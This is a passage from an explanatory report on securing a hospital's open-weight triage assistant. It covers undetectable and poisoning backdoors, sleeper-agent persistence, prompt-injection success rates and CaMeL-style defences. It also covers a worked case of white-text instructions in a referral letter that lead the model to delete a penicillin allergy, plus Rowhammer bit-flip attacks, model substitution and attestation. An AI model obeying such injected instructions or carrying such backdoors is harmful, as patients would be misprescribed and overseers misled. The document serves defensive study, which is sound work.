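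Some published tests are easier than the task the hospital would face. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a model's answers move from a safe baseline. The test used 40 responses from one model with a known backdoor, and half of them were to prompts that already contained the trigger, which the hospital would have to find first.

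The hospital can still run some useful tests with few resources. It can change details in past cases that should not matter, such as the patient's name, the layout of the referral letter or the date on the server, and check whether the triage level changes. It should record the tool calls as well as the answers, since the visible answer in *SilentCall* showed no sign of the attack. Passing these tests rules out only the triggers that the hospital tried.

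### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a model can be backdoored so that no efficient test can tell it from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

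Their first result covers a tester who can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. An attacker can take any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and add a mechanism based on digital signatures. Anyone with the secret key can then alter an input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever output they want. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and the hospital's signed manifest depends on the same assumption.

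The second result is stronger but covers fewer kinds of model. The tester may examine all the weights and the training data, and the attacker must use the prescribed training method and data, tampering only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other is a network with a single hidden layer, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large random network. They left open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, so they have not proved it for a language model like the hospital's.

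*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) found a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. They cannot plant a trigger rule that the model can learn but a defender with equally many labelled examples cannot, because the defender can run the same training. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who writes to the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and it concerns working out the trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists.

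Even if nobody can find a backdoor, it may be possible to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways:

- The trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that it did not choose. This takes considerably more computing than the training alone, and it does not help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise as well as its computers.
- The client could train the model a little further. Their signature-based backdoors survive this.
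- The client could add random noise to every input, to drown out the attacker's small changes. This works only if the client knows how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger ones.

Experiments with language models have had similar results. In the research on "sleeper agents" that Reese and colleagues summarise, backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against adversarial prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved because a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left.

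### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. If people scan 100,000 models, the results are as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **5,085** | **94,915** | **100,000** |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. The scanner is fairly accurate, but there are so many clean models that the small share it wrongly flags accounts for most of the alarms.

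For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner meets this rate, its makers would have to test it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Adding a second scanner would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, because about a quarter of the models flagged by both would then be backdoored. But their mistakes may not be independent, since a natural trojan could easily cause a false alarm in both.

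The figure of one in 1,000 is invented. Nobody knows the true rate, which surely differs by source. If one in ten models from anonymous uploaders had a backdoor, two thirds of the alarms about those models would be correct.

The hospital only has to choose a model, though, not prove anything about the publisher. If another model would do the job equally well, the hospital can reject the first one after an alarm, even though the alarm is probably false. A clean model has a 5% chance of triggering such an alarm. A scan without an alarm is also useful, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, provided the attacker hasn't designed the backdoor to evade the scanner.

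### The hospital's choice

The hospital has four options, and it can combine them.

One option is to trust the model's source. A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose and many users who might notice something odd. But 250 documents from the public web might be enough to poison its model without the publisher knowing.

The hospital can reasonably start by scanning the model with Microsoft's scanner, though the model is five times as large as any the scanner was tested on. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. If the publisher has also released the parent model, the hospital can compare the two as well.

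The hospital can fine-tune the model again on its own clean data. That may weaken a backdoor, but it may also make the assistant worse at triage, and the hospital would have to test and sign the new weights. If fine-tuning activates the backdoor, the hospital would cause the problem it was trying to prevent. Fine-tuning makes sense if the hospital needs it for accuracy anyway, but not as a security measure alone.

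Finally, the hospital can limit what the model can do. This is the only option that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor or guessing what the attacker wanted. If the assistant can access only the triage-level field, a hidden tool call can do little, and no trigger can override the fixed rule that sends patients with certain vital signs straight to a doctor. A backdoor could still wrongly assign level 4 to a patient whose vital signs look normal, so the hospital should also choose a reputable publisher and scan the model, but set the limits as if both precautions had failed.

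## Limiting the damage from hostile input

An attacker who can't alter the model, its settings or its guidelines can still send the assistant something to read. Besides prompt injection, hostile input includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them.

### Adversarial examples

Suppose a simple program looks for fractures in X-ray images of one million pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If the total is high, it reports a fracture. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for anyone to see, and makes each pixel brighter or darker depending on which lowers the total. The total falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01.

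Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but many behave roughly like it when the changes are small. Anyone who has the weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without them, an attacker can practise on a similar model or send many slightly different inputs and watch the output.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attackers on text swap words or rephrase sentences until the output changes. A patient who has read online which phrases lead to level 2 could do this without a computer. In adversarial training, developers add altered inputs with the right answers to the training data, but this protects mainly against the kinds of change they thought of. In the hospital, an altered complaint affects one patient, and the fixed rule on vital signs still applies because it does not depend on the wording of the complaint.

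### Prompt injection and why filters miss it

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one, the attacker hides it in a document that the application reads, such as a poisoned guideline or an email. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed, including the triage assistant.

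Indirect attacks tend to succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

A filter cannot easily remove hostile instructions, because instructions and data reach the model in a single sequence and the filter can distinguish them only by their wording. Referral letters, for example, are full of legitimate instructions such as "Stop the beta blocker and repeat the ECG." Deleting these sentences loses medical information, but letting them through allows an attacker to disguise hostile instructions as clinical ones.

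### How well training and filters work

Training the model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads is the weakest defence. It is also the easiest for an operator, who only has to choose a model that does this well.

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject prompts into leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one that it organised with government institutes and AI developers. Gray Swan turned the most transferable attacks into a benchmark, which in September had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. In December, the company also launched a public tracker, whose results iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report. The table gives the chance that an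 attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Source of the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Tracker, December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Tracker, December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | Tracker, December 2026 | 94.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | 1.0% |
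| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | 9.2% |

The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with a single attempt. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and its models rank close behind the two Gemini 4 models on the tracker. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These rates depend on the attacks as well as the model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures that put the rate for Opus 5 at 2.0% in July. By September, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the reported results, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

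An attacker who learns from failures succeeds much more often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 57% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 91% of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

The figure for Fable 5.1 includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate filter flags a request as possible help with a cyberattack. All the successful attacks were among the roughly 64% of requests that went to Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive, but the filter may have diverted the hardest requests. The results also show that a filter meant to prevent help with cyberattacks can increase the risk from hostile input by sending requests to an older model.

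Filters for prompt injection run before or after the model. Anthropic's "probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes other filters that rewrite the text to remove anything that looks like an instruction. In the test with the stronger attacker, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Such a filter is therefore much more useful against a mass email than against an attacker who keeps trying.

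The hospital is at greater risk than these figures suggest. It runs an open-weight model, and the two open-weight models in the table had the highest rates. Its own model may resist better, but the hospital would have to test that. A limit on attempts also helps less, because an attacker can practise on their own copy of the model and send only the letter that works best, though they would still have to guess the hospital's system prompt and tools.

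### Separating instructions from untrusted text

Markers that label the referral letter as data make some attacks harder, but the model may still follow an instruction placed between them. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a stronger separation, the dual-LLM pattern, which uses two models that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls privileged and quarantined. The privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a list of symptoms. A hidden instruction can therefore mislead the quarantined model without giving the attacker direct access to a tool.

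With this pattern, an attacker can still change the data the plan uses. If the plan is to email a report to the address given in a letter, an attacker who changes the address gets the report, even though the plan ran as intended.

### The referral letter

A family doctor's practice sends a referral letter for a woman with a chest infection. Someone has broken into the practice's email account and added a line to the letter, in white type on the white page, saying that the penicillin allergy in her record is a mistake and must be deleted. The nurse can't see the line but copies it into the assistant with the rest of the letter.

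If the model has write access to the whole record, it may call the record tool and delete the allergy. The nurse sees a plausible level 3 on the screen and no sign of the deletion. Two days later, a doctor on the ward checks the record, finds no allergy and prescribes penicillin. The assistant's change is in the log, but nobody has a reason to look there until the patient reacts.

The remedy is least privilege, the rule that a tool gets only the permissions it needs. If the assistant can write only to the triage-level field, as proposed earlier, the record system will reject the deletion even if the hidden line leads the assistant to attempt it. The assistant should also use a temporary login with the nurse's permissions instead of a shared account with broad permissions.

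Narrow permissions don't protect the field that the assistant is allowed to fill in, so a line asking for level 4 could still work. The same problem occurs wherever an attacker can misuse a permitted action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected prompt can make it send confidential data in a message that looks ordinary.

With a draft-only tool, the assistant could propose changes to other fields without making them. The deletion would appear in a list of drafts, and the allergy would remain in the record unless a staff member opened the draft and saved it under their own name. Unsaved drafts would expire at the end of the shift. The system has to keep drafts out of the assistant's later input, or a false one could mislead it again even though no one had accepted it.

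**With approval by a nurse**, the assistant asks before it makes the change. If the model writes the question, the hidden line can influence that too, and the nurse may read "Update record with details from referral letter?" and click yes. The record system should therefore generate the question from the actual command and show the old value, the new value and the source: "Allergies: penicillin → none. Source: referral letter." A nurse who reads this has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

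### Approval fatigue

People who answer hundreds of harmless approval questions tend to stop reading them. If each of the 2,000 daily requests ended in such a question, the 150 nurses and doctors would each answer about 13 a day. If one question in 10,000 came from an attack, each person would see an attack about once every two years. At ten seconds per question, the department would also spend more than five hours a day on approvals.

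Even an attentive person may not recognise an attack. VentureBeat reports that Willison doubts whether ordinary users can spot an agent's suspicious actions. Emergency department staff may not know why a practice would correct an allergy record, and the patient may be too ill to explain.

The hospital should therefore rarely ask staff for approval. Saving the triage level needs no separate question, because the nurse has to look at the level anyway. If the hospital allows the assistant to propose changes to allergies or medicines, these might produce 20 questions a day, few enough for someone to phone the practice when in doubt. The hospital can also measure staff attention by adding some obviously wrong proposals, which the record system would refuse to save, and counting how many people approve them.

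### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on the dual-LLM pattern. It fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text and then tracks where every piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, sets out how it works. Applied to the referral letter, the steps would be as follows:

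1. The nurse asks the assistant to triage the patient with the help of the letter and save the level. The privileged model sees this request but not the letter.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: extract the symptoms from the letter, find the matching guidelines, determine a level, save the level.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line.
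4. When the program needs the symptoms, the interpreter passes the letter to the quarantined model, which returns a list.
5. The interpreter stores the list with two labels, called capabilities. One records the sources of the data, in this case the letter, and the other records who may read it. Data derived from the list inherits these labels.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the hospital's policies. One policy might forbid sending anything from a patient's record to an outside address.

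The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no step that edits allergies, and nothing in the letter can add one. The labels also close the gap in the dual-LLM pattern, since a policy can use them to block an email whose address came from an untrusted document.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines office tasks with injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the performance comparable and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. A fixed plan limits the assistant whenever the next step depends on what a document says. If the letter refers to an attached protocol that the plan didn't anticipate, the assistant can't decide halfway through to follow it.

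CaMeL also has a serious weakness for triage, because an injection can still change the value that the quarantined model returns. If the hidden line makes the model leave breathlessness off the list, the program will run correctly but save a level 4. One remedy would be to determine the level twice, with and without the letter, and use the more urgent result. A letter could then move a patient up the queue but never down. An attacker could still cause delays by making many patients look urgent.

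### Successors to CaMeL

Much of the later work deals with what CaMeL can guarantee and how to check it. CaMeL evaluates its policies only when the program is about to call a tool. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. For example, a rule could require the assistant to look up the guidelines before saving a level. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that Python makes such checks difficult because a program can change a variable's type or inspect its own code while running. It suggests a stricter language with the labels built in.

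*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the approach to several agents working together, where an instruction hidden in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to the agent that coordinates the work.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines CaMeL and FIDES, a related design whose creators proved a security theorem for one particular agent loop. It warns that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine these exceptions closely. If the hospital let any administrator approve a blocked email, for instance, the guarantee would depend on that administrator's judgement.

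*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines when an agent with a fixed plan is secure. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never follows untrusted instructions. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This comparison isolates the damage due to injection, so an agent can be secure by this definition and still have a harmful plan, such as sending every patient's record to the wrong department.

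### Whether a model can be trusted with tools

Some people at the leading developers think that models are becoming resistant enough to prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Tests do show progress. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when the model operated a graphical interface. In Anthropic's September test of such tasks, also with 200 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of 14 scenarios. In another test, with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against it.

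That last result, however, depended on two filters, one for incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 2.6% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the same point about an earlier model's perfect score and adds that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Others hold that only limits outside the model can give assurance. Schneier, a security expert, thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, though developers can improve resistance in specific cases. Cisco tested 15 models and found that attackers who continued a conversation over several turns succeeded in 8% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. It concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible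 to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. These success rates are weak evidence about today's best agents, because Cisco tested older models and its attackers chatted with the model directly instead of placing instructions in a document.

Attackers also improve. In February, every attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed, over 200 attempts. Seven months later, a stronger attacker succeeded in nine out of ten coding attempts against the newer Opus 5. Anthropic regards that attacker as unrealistically strong because it had practised on the test scenarios. That objection is fair for a closed model inside an unknown application, but weaker for the hospital, because anyone can download its model.

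The stronger argument is for limits outside the model wherever a tool can do lasting harm. A record system that blocks the deletion of allergies will do so however clever the next letter is, whereas a resistance rate only describes past attacks. But permission settings cannot detect that a triage level of 4 should have been a 2. For that, the hospital still depends on the model's resistance, the rule on vital signs and the nurse, so it should choose the most resistant model it can run as well as restrict the tool. A company whose agent only summarises public web pages could reasonably rely on a resistant model alone.

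## Checking that the running model is the approved one

The signature check on the model's files ends once the model has loaded. The weights then stay in GPU memory for weeks, so the hospital needs other evidence that the assistant is still running the approved model. Faulty hardware can corrupt the weights or the calculations. A company that hosts the model can serve a different one under the same name, and an intruder who controls the server can make it send false reports about itself.

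### What one flipped bit does to a weight

In a common 16-bit number format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. If the exponent bits spell the whole number e and the fraction bits spell f, then for all but the smallest and largest values of e:

weight = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and f is 0. If the first exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, e becomes 30 (11110) and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight changes only to about 0.5005. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. Flipping the first one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

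Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong value without raising an alarm. It can also happen during a calculation, while every stored weight is still correct.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) protects stored values by keeping a few check bits with each small block of data. When the GPU reads a block, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not locate the flipped bits, so it reports an error. Three or more flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and passes on wrong data.

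### Memory errors that an attacker causes

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. If a program activates one row rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data without permission.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and arranged for another user's image-recognition model to occupy the memory around them. When they flipped the first exponent bit of a weight, the accuracy of the best of five models fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. The attack required the attacker to share the card with the victim and error correction (ECC) to be off, as it is by default on the A6000. Turning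 ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Nurses would soon notice if an assistant became useless. A subtler change would be more dangerous. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted a backdoor by flipping bits.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to enable ECC, and said that the risk varied with the memory, platform and settings, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some newer cards have error correction built into the memory chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says it is always on.

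A year later, largely the same research group defeated ECC in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, their attack flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four types of workstation card. These flips included 387 pairs that ECC could have detected but not corrected, and two triples that it could have missed altogether. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the card until someone reset it. After four days of preparation, an ordinary user could also take full control of the host computer. The attack produced no flips on the other cards they tested, which included newer workstation models.

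NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with isolating the host computer's memory, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG (2026), a research computing network that passed on this guidance, warns against treating ECC as a complete fix. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that there is no patch and that the researchers say a full remedy needs new hardware.

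The hospital doesn't share its GPUs, so an attacker would first have to run a program on them, perhaps through a malicious software package. An attacker who could do that would probably have easier ways to alter the assistant. Rowhammer is a more serious problem for companies that rent out shares of a GPU.

### How often hardware miscalculates

Accidental corruption is a risk for everyone, and the best figures come from companies that train large models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs to such corruption, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

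Counting only interruptions understates the problem. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. They found 18 incidents, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, only three of which had caused a visible failure.

If the hospital's assistant runs on four GPUs around the clock, it uses about 35,000 GPU-hours a year. At ByteDance's rate, it would average one incident every 55 years. But all 18 of ByteDance's incidents came from 13 GPUs with permanent faults, so most hospitals would never have an incident, while one with a faulty GPU could have them repeatedly. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000.

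The usual warning signs are little help in finding a faulty GPU. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre GPU and found that only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", the values that software can easily recognise as wrong. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. The number of errors ECC reported was unrelated to the corruption, because the faults were in the calculating circuits. Lei and colleagues also found a GPU whose memory had flipped a single bit without triggering ECC, which is designed to correct such flips.

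Testing hardware before use isn't enough either. About 40% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues recorded appeared around a year after installation, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Many faults show up only with particular operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Ma and colleagues compared 15 faulty machines with healthy ones. In one test, three of the faulty machines made no errors, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one kind of calculation.

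It is more reliable to repeat real work and compare the results with those from healthy hardware. For the hospital, this means rerunning past triage cases with known outputs, and doing so regularly because a faulty GPU will pass many of the tests.

### Why healthy hardware can give different answers

Such a comparison assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which is often not true of a language model. One reason is that the software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. An operator can remove this randomness by setting the software to always pick the most probable token.

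The other reason is rounding. In the 16-bit format described above, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of small calculations, and the order in which it combines the results can depend on the software, the number of GPUs or how many requests it is processing at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

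Zheng and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of every calculation, so that healthy GPUs produce identical bits. In ByteDance's training runs, this changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, though a program that answers users' requests may slow down more. The hospital controls its own servers, so it can do the same for its test cases, as long as it runs each case alone and uses the same software, settings and type of GPU as when it recorded the reference output. Any difference is then reason to raise an alarm. The hospital has to record new references after a software update.

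### Detecting a substituted model

A customer who rents a model over the internet sees only its answers and can't fix the order of the host's calculations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why a host might quietly serve a different model. A smaller or quantised model is cheaper to run, and a busy host may divert requests to whichever version has spare capacity.

Statistical tests can allow for normal variation if the customer has a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one for open-weight models. The auditor sends a prompt to the host once and to the trusted copy many times, gives every answer a numerical score, and notes where the host's answer ranks among the others. If both models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly.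 The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from that. Random token choice doesn't cause false alarms, because it affects both models equally.

The number of answers needed depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the approved model assigns level 2 to a certain borderline patient in 70% of runs, and the hospital simply counts how often the host's model does so. If p is the approved model's rate and q the rate it wants to detect, the number of runs is approximately:

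n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real substitution. The results for three invented substitutions are:

| What the host does | Share of level 2 answers | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a clearly different model | 50% | 44 |
| Serves a similar model | 60% | 172 |
| Serves the similar model for one request in ten | 69% | about 16,600 |

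It is very hard to detect a host that only occasionally substitutes another model. A dishonest host can also try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the approved model, so test prompts should look like ordinary requests.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, hourly testing would raise more than one a day. Reducing the chance to 0.1% lowers this to about nine a year, but the test for the similar model then needs about 370 runs instead of 172. Even a correct alarm shows only that the outputs have changed, which may be due to a harmless software update.

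### How remote attestation works

An intruder who controls the hospital's server could use the genuine model to answer the test cases and an altered one to answer the nurses' requests. So the hospital also needs evidence from hardware that the intruder can't easily manipulate.

Measured boot records what the server started. Each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to a security chip. The chip hashes its stored value together with the new hash and stores the result. Programs can add to this record but can't erase anything until the server restarts, so a tampered program can't remove the hash that an earlier program made of it.

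Protected execution goes further by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the computer's operating system and administrators can't read it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

Remote attestation lets another computer check the record. The hospital could use the separate machine that already stores the hashes of its logs:

1. **Challenge:** The checking machine sends the server a new random number.
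2. **Measurement:** The server's security chip or processor collects the hashes recorded since the last start.
3. **Signature:** It signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that never leaves the hardware, and sends them back with a certificate that traces the key to the manufacturer.
4. **Comparison:** The checking machine verifies the signature and certificate, makes sure the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with its approved list.

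Without the random number, an intruder could record yesterday's valid reply and send it again today.

A successful attestation shows that genuine hardware recorded the approved hashes, provided nobody has stolen the hardware's key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code was loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the approved serving software has a security flaw, the attestation will still succeed.

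It may also miss changes made after loading. *TPM-Attest* (2026) notes that Linux measures files when they are opened and can't detect code that someone later injects into a running program. The model's weights are covered only if a measured program hashes them and adds the result to the record, so the hospital should include its signature-checking script in the measured start-up sequence. The GPUs may also be outside the protected area. Spoczynski and Melara rely on a planned extension of Intel's TDX to include them in it.

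### Attacks on protected hardware

According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, anyone who relies on SEV-SNP has to trust AMD, its firmware and whoever has physical possession of the machine. Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that physical possession matters in practice. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes, both use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. They work because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and changing that requires new hardware.

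*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that attackers could use TEE.fail to extract a key that Intel's TDX uses to certify attestations. The paper's own attack uses software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could sign false attestations.

AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. Still, in response to an earlier attack, BadRAM, it added a memory check at startup, and the attestation shows whether that check was completed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that a later attack using an inserted device bypassed this kind of check.

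The physical attacks are a minor concern for a hospital with its own server in a locked room, because the main threat is an intruder on the network. A customer who rents a model is more exposed to them because the host has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, but their security protects the customer from outsiders, not from the host.

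### A schedule for the hospital

The hospital could keep 200 invented patient cases with reference outputs recorded on healthy GPUs, and check the assistant as follows:

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| At loading | Signatures of all files; attestation of the server; that ECC is on; 50 of the 200 cases. Then record a hash of the weights in GPU memory |
| Every hour | Hash of the weights in GPU memory; attestation; 5 of the 200 cases; counts of memory errors and GPU resets |
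| After any restart | Everything under "At loading", plus the reason for the restart |

The hospital has to compute the reference hash from the weights in GPU memory right after a verified load, because serving software often arranges them differently in memory than in the files. Spoczynski and Melara give GPU memory speeds of 1 TB/s or more, so reading 140 GB takes a fraction of a second, and hashing will take most of the time.

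At five seconds each, 50 cases take about four minutes. Running all 200 would take about 17 minutes, but staff switch to paper after 10. The hourly cases add 120 requests a day to the usual 2,000 and cover the full set every 40 hours.

A sudden rise in corrected memory errors can mean failing memory or a Rowhammer attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter on the cards they attacked became unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a steady count doesn't rule out an attack.

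A restart can make a fault seem to disappear. One of ByteDance's GPUs passed every diagnostic test right after a reboot, but Lei and colleagues saw the same fault return a month later. The hospital should record the GPU involved in each failed check and replace any GPU that fails again, even if it has passed every test in between.

If the model becomes corrupted just after an hourly check, the assistant can give about 83 answers before the next check. The rule on vital signs still protects some of the patients affected. When a check fails, the assistant should stop showing triage levels and staff should follow the recovery plan.

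### If the hospital rents the model

A hospital that rents its model can't hash the weights or read the error counters. It can have the contract specify the model version and the number of bits per weight, and rule out changes without the hospital's consent.

The hospital can also ask the host for attestation that covers the GPUs. The signed reply should contain a public key whose private half exists only inside the attested machine. If the hospital encrypts its requests with that key, the host can't read them or divert them to a different machine. The hospital also needs to know which software and weights the approved hashes stand for, or it can confirm only that nothing has changed.

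For an open-weight model, the hospital can rent GPUs from another company for a day, run a verified copy and record how often it gives each answer. It can then spread the 370 test runs over a week, at about 53 a day. If each weekly test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the hospital would get one roughly every 19 years, but a substitution could go unnoticed for a week or more.

Nobody outside the developer and its hosts has a trusted copy of a closed model, so the hospital can only compare new answers with those it recorded when it approved the service. That may reveal a later change, but it can't show whether the host was serving the promised model at the time of approval.

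## Measuring reliability in daily use

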